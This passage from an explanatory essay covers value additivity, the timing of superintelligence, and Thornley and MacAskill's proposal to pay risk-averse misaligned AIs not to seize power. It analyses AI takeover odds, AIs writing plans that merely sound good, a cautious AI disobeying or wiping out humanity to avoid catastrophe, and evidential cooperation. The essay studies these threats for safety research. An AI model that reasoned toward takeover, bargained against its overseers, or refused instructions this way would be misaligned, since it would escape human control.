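| Every star good | 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Every star settled, one part in 10²² bad | about 1 | just under 0.5 | about 1 |
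| A million galaxies good, a million bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus one good solar system | 10⁻²² | about 0 | 0.5 |

With separate limits, the third future isn't mostly great, even though only one part in 10²² of it is bad. The same fraction of the world's total wealth, about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. To reach 90% of the limit, the same civilisation would need to keep bad things below about one part in 10²³. On a linear view, such rare horrors hardly affect the total, but it is a disaster if the civilisation stays small. With separate limits, the rare horrors are a disaster and staying small hardly matters.

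A lower limit also makes it too easy to justify further horrors. A world with 999 solar systems of horrors and nothing good scores −0.999. Adding a trillion more solar systems of horrors, along with a good society a hundredth the size of a solar system, raises the separate score to about −0.990. The joint method avoids that result but gives a similar one for gambles. Starting from −0.999, it ranks an even chance of either cancelling all the horrors or adding a trillion more above leaving the world unchanged, because the gamble's expected score is about −0.5.

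We could remove the lower limit so that bad things count in full. With separate scores, a single solar system of horrors would then cancel everything good in the universe. With joint scores, a one-in-a-million chance of a future with a net total of a billion bad solar systems would count as −1,000. That would far outweigh a near-certain chance of the best future, so extinction would be preferable.

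Forethought concludes that a mostly great future is easy to reach on only a narrow range of views. These views put a low limit on the value of the difference humanity makes and count good and bad together, which leads to the sudden jump in the last row of the table. That jump is a serious objection to them, but it is less decisive because linear views also have serious problems.

### Doubts about linear value

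MacAskill has described one of these problems. Imagine a society confined to our solar system in which everyone is happy and free, war has ended and nature has recovered. On a linear view, we should give up this society for a 10% chance of one 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. He finds that hard to accept, and distrusting tiny probabilities doesn't avoid the conclusion, since 10% isn't tiny. But he also thinks the alternatives are deeply problematic, and says he has no positive view he is excited about.

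Mogensen doubts that we need to ask whether value is linear in resources. If the population is fixed, extra resources presumably bring diminishing returns. What matters is whether some achievable futures are many orders of magnitude better than the one we expect. This could be true even if value eventually levels off, as long as it levels off high enough. One reply is that people usually believe in a limit because a happy solar system already seems good enough, and a limit based on that intuition would be low.

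Even under average utilitarianism, value could be linear in resources. If one being's welfare could grow in proportion to its resources, average utilitarians could give that being all the resources, and average welfare would grow in proportion too. So whether the future has to be enormous to be nearly as good as possible depends on how much resources can improve an individual's welfare, as well as on how value combines across individuals.

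Forethought considers someone who is unsure which of these views is correct and gives equal credence to one unbounded view and two bounded ones. If extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1 on every view, a utopia confined to the solar system scores almost 0 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is about 0.53, so a 54% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be slightly better than a guaranteed solar-system utopia.

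But scoring views this way makes their influence depend on how large we think the universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the discovery should have cut the unbounded view's influence on any project of fixed size to less than a billionth of what it was. Forethought calls this absurd and thinks more plausible methods give the unbounded view more influence, at least when every option is better than extinction.

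### When should we build superintelligence?

The choice of view makes a large practical difference to how long we should wait before building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. They can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and disease, they might live another 1,400. Suppose launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone. It still raises their life expectancy if

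(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to their lives, the threshold falls to 33%.

This is also a sum, since it adds up the expected years of everyone alive. What it leaves out is anyone not yet born.

To see how much that omission matters, suppose safety research reduces the risk by 10% of its current level each year, and 2.5% of existing people die each year. In Bostrom's model, existing people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Now suppose we instead care only about whether humanity survives to have a long future. If waiting carries a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, and a successful launch would end those risks, then by the same reasoning we should wait until the risk from launching is about 1%.

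| Risk of launching today | Best wait for existing people | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |

The waits in the last column depend on how dangerous waiting is. If other causes had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, the waits would fall to about 8 and 17 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two kinds of risk and finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

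Counting extra years of life for less changes the best launch time less than including future generations does. In one version of Bostrom's model, life after a successful launch is twice as good and people discount the future by 3% a year. With a 50% initial risk, the best wait is 6.7 years if each year of life counts equally, and 8.4 years if extra years count for less. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the system to study.

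In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and for treating people as if they cared only about their own well-being. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also argues that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, an objection that doesn't depend on whether value adds up.

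In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out each part's implications separately. This approach is reasonable, but the table shows that we can infer little from the result about what to do if future people also count.

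*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that an AI takeover would not forfeit the astronomical number of future lives, because AI systems that killed us would probably go on to build their own civilisation and settle the galaxies. The main loss would then be the deaths of eight billion people, which we have to weigh against the lives that faster medical progress would save. On this view, it would be worth delaying AI by a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to cut it by one.

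Those judgements make sense if only existing people count. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of everyone alive, so a year's delay saves lives overall only if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. But someone with linear values also cares how good a universe filled by AI systems would be. Suppose a human-led future would achieve 1% of the best possible value and an AI-led one 0.9%. If the best future is worth 10²³ good lives, the difference is worth 10²⁰ of them, over ten billion times as many as the people alive today.

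## How does additivity change bargains with AI and with distant agents?

If an AI system might try to seize power, people could offer it something in return for not trying. How much they would have to offer depends on whether the system's values are linear in resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* imagines a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, that wants as many paperclips as possible. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning control of the universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If every unit of resources makes the same number of paperclips, rebelling is worth as much to the AI as getting half the universe for certain, so it will refuse any smaller offer.

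Even half the universe is enough only if the AI is sure that people will keep their promise. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will, the offer has to be 50/51 of the universe, or about 98%. An AI with that much could probably take the rest, and it would have little reason to believe such an offer.

### Why $394 can be enough

Thornley and MacAskill's solution is to train AI systems to be risk-averse in resources. Suppose the AI's utility is 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. A successful rebellion gives it a utility of almost 1 and a failed one gives it 0, so rebelling is worth 0.5. If cooperating brings a 51% chance of receiving x dollars and otherwise nothing, the AI cooperates when

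0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This means exp(−0.01x) must be less than 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about 393.2. An offer of $394 is therefore enough, however large the universe is.

More generally, suppose the AI thinks payment has probability p if it cooperates and takeover has probability q if it rebels. With utility 1 − exp(−αw), the payment must exceed

(1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)).

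The table uses α = 0.01.

| Chance of payment | Chance of takeover | Offer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | $71 |
| 90% | 50% | $82 |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 |
| 99% | 98% | $460 |
| 50% | 50% | no offer is enough |

The AI has to think payment is more likely than a successful takeover, but the difference can be small.

The $394 is the present value of all future payments, which amounts to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more than this, in case developers misjudge how cautious or trusting the AI is. They would also pay every running copy separately, because copies may not care about each other's income. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would have to be 10,000 times larger, or about $1,000 a day. They think even that could be an affordable price for a superintelligent system's labour.

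Too much caution causes a different problem, because it can lead the AI to choose a small, nearly certain gain from stealing over a much larger but less certain reward for cooperating. Suppose the AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α = 0.01, stealing is worth 0.09 and cooperating 0.50, so it cooperates. With a more cautious α = 0.1, stealing is worth 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so it steals.

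The cautious AI may still have additive values. If it cares only about paperclips, it ranks outcomes that involve no risk by how many paperclips they contain. The large offers needed to bargain with an AI therefore result from linear values combined with risk neutrality, not from additivity alone.

Current models are much less cautious than this. Mikaelson and colleagues found that four leading models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued gambles at roughly 15% below their expected value, and GPT-5.6 Sol at about 8% below. An agent with α = 0.01 would value a 50% chance of winning any sum, however large, at less than $70. Cheap deals would therefore require models to be much more cautious, including at stakes far beyond those in training.

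### Would the AI trust the offer?

An AI has reasons to doubt a promise of payment. Its developers control almost everything it reads, and both developers and users will probably make many fake offers. If the payment is due years from now, society may change so much that nobody honours the promise.

Thornley and MacAskill suggest that companies start making real payments during training, state their commitments publicly, and reserve a communication channel that nobody uses for fake offers. Small payments make this easier because a company can build up a record of paying a few dollars a day, but not of handing over galaxies.

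Caution also makes it harder for a rival to outbid the developers. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay $394 and at most a 50% chance that a rival will pay, it will stay with its developers even if the rival offers the whole universe. A linear AI would side with a rival it barely trusted if the promise were large enough.

### Powerful AIs and missed warnings

A sufficiently powerful AI might be almost certain that its rebellion would succeed. A guaranteed $800 has a utility of about 0.9997, so even an AI that fully trusted the offer would rebel if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit. They hope to make deals with weaker systems and pay them to help make later ones safe. A weaker system might be the same AI earlier in training, when it has more reason to suspect that an apparent chance to take over is a test.

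A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* objected that risk-averse AIs might accept deals until they were strong enough to take over, while risk-neutral AIs might rebel earlier and fail, which would warn everyone of the danger. A reader of Forethought's newsletter also worried about losing such "warning shots".

The reply is that an AI would attempt an early takeover only if it had a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%. A cautious AI could reveal its goals more safely. Developers could give it $1,000 to spend as it likes, and if it bought paperclips, they would know something had gone wrong. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a reader asked whether paying AIs to reveal misalignment would encourage it, as paying workers to confess to disloyalty might. But the AI would receive the money before revealing anything, so the payment wouldn't depend on a confession.

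The first commenter still thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than laboratory evidence. That is probably true, but a 1% chance of losing control of the world is a large risk to take for a more convincing warning.

People may also be unable to judge the work they are paying for. Suppose they ask the AI for a plan to make its more powerful successor safe. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that if payment depends on people accepting the plan, the AI has a reason to write one that merely sounds good. Thornley answers that people could pay a wage for good behaviour whether or not they accept the plan, and a bonus years later if they have survived and can see that the advice was good. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payment made five years later would have to be about $633 to be worth $394 now.

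This gives the AI a reason to do good work that nobody can evaluate yet, if it expects that people will eventually be able to. It may have less reason to expect this if its advice is about a system that could soon take control from people.

### Fear of catastrophe

Exponential utility has no lower limit, so a cautious AI might want to take over in order to prevent even very unlikely disasters.

Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that likes blue paperclips as much as it dislikes red ones. Its utility is 1 − exp(−0.01n), where n is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. There is a 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear unless the AI takes over. Rebelling would cut that risk to 10%, yet the AI still prefers to cooperate in exchange for a 51% chance of $394.

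Suppose each dollar buys one blue paperclip. The AI wants to minimise the expected value of exp(−0.01n), and a $394 payment multiplies this by about 0.02, whether or not the red paperclips appear. Payment has a 0.51 probability of removing about 98% of the badness of the catastrophe, while rebellion has a 0.5 probability of removing practically all of it. Payment is slightly better, because 0.51 × 0.9806 is just over 0.5.

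Similar reasoning applies to an AI that wants to take over because people are unpredictable. Suppose this unpredictability multiplies the expected value of exp(−0.01n) by a factor M in every outcome except a successful takeover. That expected value is then about 0.4999M if the AI cooperates for $394 and at least 0.5M if it rebels. Lower is better, so the AI still cooperates, however large M is.

Disobedience is a more serious problem. A cautious AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people enormously, because following it would slightly increase the chance of a hellish future. The AI might even try to make humanity extinct to rule out that future. Payments help if the AI expects it could use them to make such a future less bad. But if an instruction made that future a thousand times more likely, the AI would obey only if it was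 more than 99.9% sure that it could spend its payment if that future came about.

Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies to pair this kind of caution with goals such as following instructions within limits, rather than with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare. So this caution could make an AI that aims at total human welfare more dangerous, even though it makes an AI with the wrong values safer.

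Someone else could also exploit the AI's fear by threatening to create red paperclips unless it helped them. Thornley replied that developers can watch the AI more closely than an outsider can, and could reward it for reporting threats. The critic also pointed out that developers could confiscate or lose an AI's savings in any year, whereas an escape attempt would risk them only once.

Thornley answered that the AI effectively cares only about its next $400, but this is true only of gains. For an AI with $2,000 in savings and α = 0.01, losing everything would lower its utility about 500 million times as much as any gain could raise it. It would therefore be safer to have the AI spend its pay quickly than to let it save.

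### Would an AI reason its way out of caution?

Thornley and MacAskill agree that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise, but they argue that an AI with this preference would have little reason to change it. Exponential utility satisfies the standard axioms, so nobody can use it to money-pump the AI.

According to long-run arguments, caution is self-defeating when an agent makes many choices. One favourable gamble may be too risky, but luck tends to average out over a thousand. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, uses this kind of argument against a theory that gives agents an additional sensitivity to risk. If agents evaluate whole courses of action, the theory recommends roughly what ordinary expected utility theory does. Wilkinson (2023), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, argues that these arguments don't refute risk-averse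 theories. They don't apply to exponential utility in any case, because an agent with that utility function who refuses one gamble also refuses a thousand independent copies of it.

The many-copies argument replaces repeated choices with many similar agents. It relies on *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an act by what we should expect to happen if we learned that we had chosen it. Suppose a thousand distant copies of an agent each choose between one flourishing galaxy for certain and an even chance of three or none. The copies will all choose alike, but their gambles are independent. If they value a total of G galaxies at G/(G + 1), a thousand sure galaxies are worth about 0.9990 and a thousand gambles about 0.9993, so an agent that would refuse the gamble if it were alone should accept it.

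In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that evidential decision theory implies risk neutrality in moral decisions, given plausible empirical assumptions. But the many-copies argument fails for exponential utility for the same reason that the long-run arguments do.

So neither argument gives an AI with exponential utility a reason to become risk-neutral, though it might still abandon caution for other reasons. People who reject the average view because of the Egyptians do so because they find its implications unacceptable, not because it is inconsistent. An AI might react in the same way to choosing $394 over the universe. We don't know whether it would have that intuition or give it any weight.

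### Sharing with agents we can't contact

Evidential decision theory might also allow agents with different values to cooperate without contact. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the players are sufficiently similar, one player's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. A large universe may contain many agents who reason as we do but want different things. If we take their values into account, that might therefore be evidence that they will take ours into account.

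*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) develops a mathematical model of this idea. A small case shows how the gains arise. A musician and a gardener live in regions that can never affect each other, and each has one unit of resources. The musician wants music everywhere and the gardener wants gardens everywhere. For each of them, the value of an outcome is the square root of the resources devoted to their aim in one region plus the square root of those devoted to it in the other. The table shows the value to the musician.

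| | Gardener keeps everything | Gardener gives half to music |
|---|---|---|
| Musician keeps everything | 1 | 1.71 |
| Musician gives half to gardens | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The musician gets more by keeping everything, whatever the gardener does. But each gets about 1.41 if both share and only 1 if neither does. Sharing helps because half a unit in each of two regions is worth more to them than a whole unit in one.

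The gain depends on how the agents' values combine within and between regions. This table compares four versions, and in each row both agents have the same type of values.

| What each agent values | Both keep | Both share |
|---|---|---|
| Square root in each region, added together | 1 | 1.41 |
| Amount in each region, added together | 1 | 1 |
| Square root in their own region only | 1 | 0.71 |
| Square root of the total across both regions | 1 | 1 |

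When values are linear within each region, the gain disappears because the music's location doesn't matter. An agent who cares only about its own region loses by sharing. In the last row, extra resources have diminishing returns, but the returns depend on the total across both regions, so spreading the resources out doesn't help. The first row combines additivity between regions with diminishing returns within each one.

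Treutlein's model assumes that an agent's utility is a sum of contributions from the other agents. Total utilitarians satisfy this assumption, but people who value average welfare across the whole universe don't. Linear agents could still gain if some regions suited one aim better than another, as in ordinary moral trade. They could also gain by giving up contests in which one side's efforts cancel the other's.

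The agents also have to work out, without negotiating, how much each should give. Oesterheld argues that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utilities, because otherwise they can miss improvements that would benefit everyone. Suppose the musician gives half a unit and the gardener gives a tenth. The musician then gets 1.02 and the gardener 1.66. If each gave another tenth, both would gain, with the musician getting 1.08 and the gardener 1.67.

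Treutlein proves that the best compromises require a shared weighted sum of the agents' values, but warns that some ways of choosing the weights leave agents worse off than if they hadn't cooperated. Some agents might also do better by cooperating only among themselves, so even agents who want to cooperate may disagree about whom to include.

### Is our choice evidence about theirs?

Everything so far depends on the contested assumption that the musician's choice is evidence about the gardener's. Under causal decision theory, only an act's effects matter, so the musician, who can't affect the gardener, should keep everything. Evidential decision theory can recommend sharing, but how much depends on the strength of the evidence.

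Suppose there is a probability c that the gardener makes the same choice as the musician because they reason alike, and that otherwise the gardener's choice is independent. If the musician gives away a fraction s, the part of the expected value that depends on this choice is

√(1 − s) + c√s.

The best fraction to give is c²/(1 + c²), which produces a value of √(1 + c²), compared with 1 for giving nothing.

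| Strength of the link, c | Best fraction to give | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.12 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.005 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

A link one tenth as strong as a perfect one produces about an eightieth of the gain. Treutlein finds a similar "double decrease" when agents become less confident that others have different values. With logarithmic returns, the gains shrink more slowly. If everyone has the same values, there is nothing to trade.

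In a large universe, the musician's choice to share is also evidence that other musicians would give up resources too, so sharing means giving up more in total. The case for sharing then depends on how strong the evidence is about people with different values relative to people with the same values, and c in the table can stand for that ratio.

Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* argues that the reasons to cooperate are much the same whatever one's values are, which suggests that the ratio could be close to 1. It also argues that a choice may be especially strong evidence about agents very similar to oneself, who are more likely to share one's values, which suggests a lower ratio. Finnveden guesses that the ratio is at least 10%, which in this example would justify giving away at least 1%.

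Only agents who care about distant regions have a reason to take part in this kind of cooperation. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* therefore leaves out civilisations with purely local values. Finnveden estimates that the cooperation multiplies the importance of helping a random distant civilisation, relative to benefiting our own values, by between 1.5 and 10. For example, the multiplier is about 2.5 if the average overlap between our values and theirs is 18% and our choices are a third as strongly linked to civilisations that don't share our values as to those that do. Finnveden describes these inputs as wild guesses, and small changes in them can alter the result considerably.

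MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that altruists who are unsure about decision theory should generally follow evidential decision theory, even if they think causal decision theory is more likely to be correct. If many similar agents exist, one agent's choice is evidence about the choices of a vast number of others, so much more is at stake if the evidential theory is correct. The argument applies most directly to additive values, on which a million good choices in separate regions can be worth a million times as much as one. But it doesn't show that our choices are linked to those of agents with different values. If our choices are linked only to those of agents who share our values, we should simply pursue those values.

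Finnveden thinks the link between people and misaligned AIs is especially doubtful, because the AIs' minds probably differ more from ours than evolved aliens' minds do. Misaligned AIs might still cooperate with distant agents whose reasoning is closer to their own. If some of those agents wanted civilisations like ours to survive, an AI that had taken over might leave humanity a solar system. A linear AI would give up only about one part in 10²² of the stars within reach by doing this, but it would still need a reason to think that its choice was evidence about what those agents would do for it.
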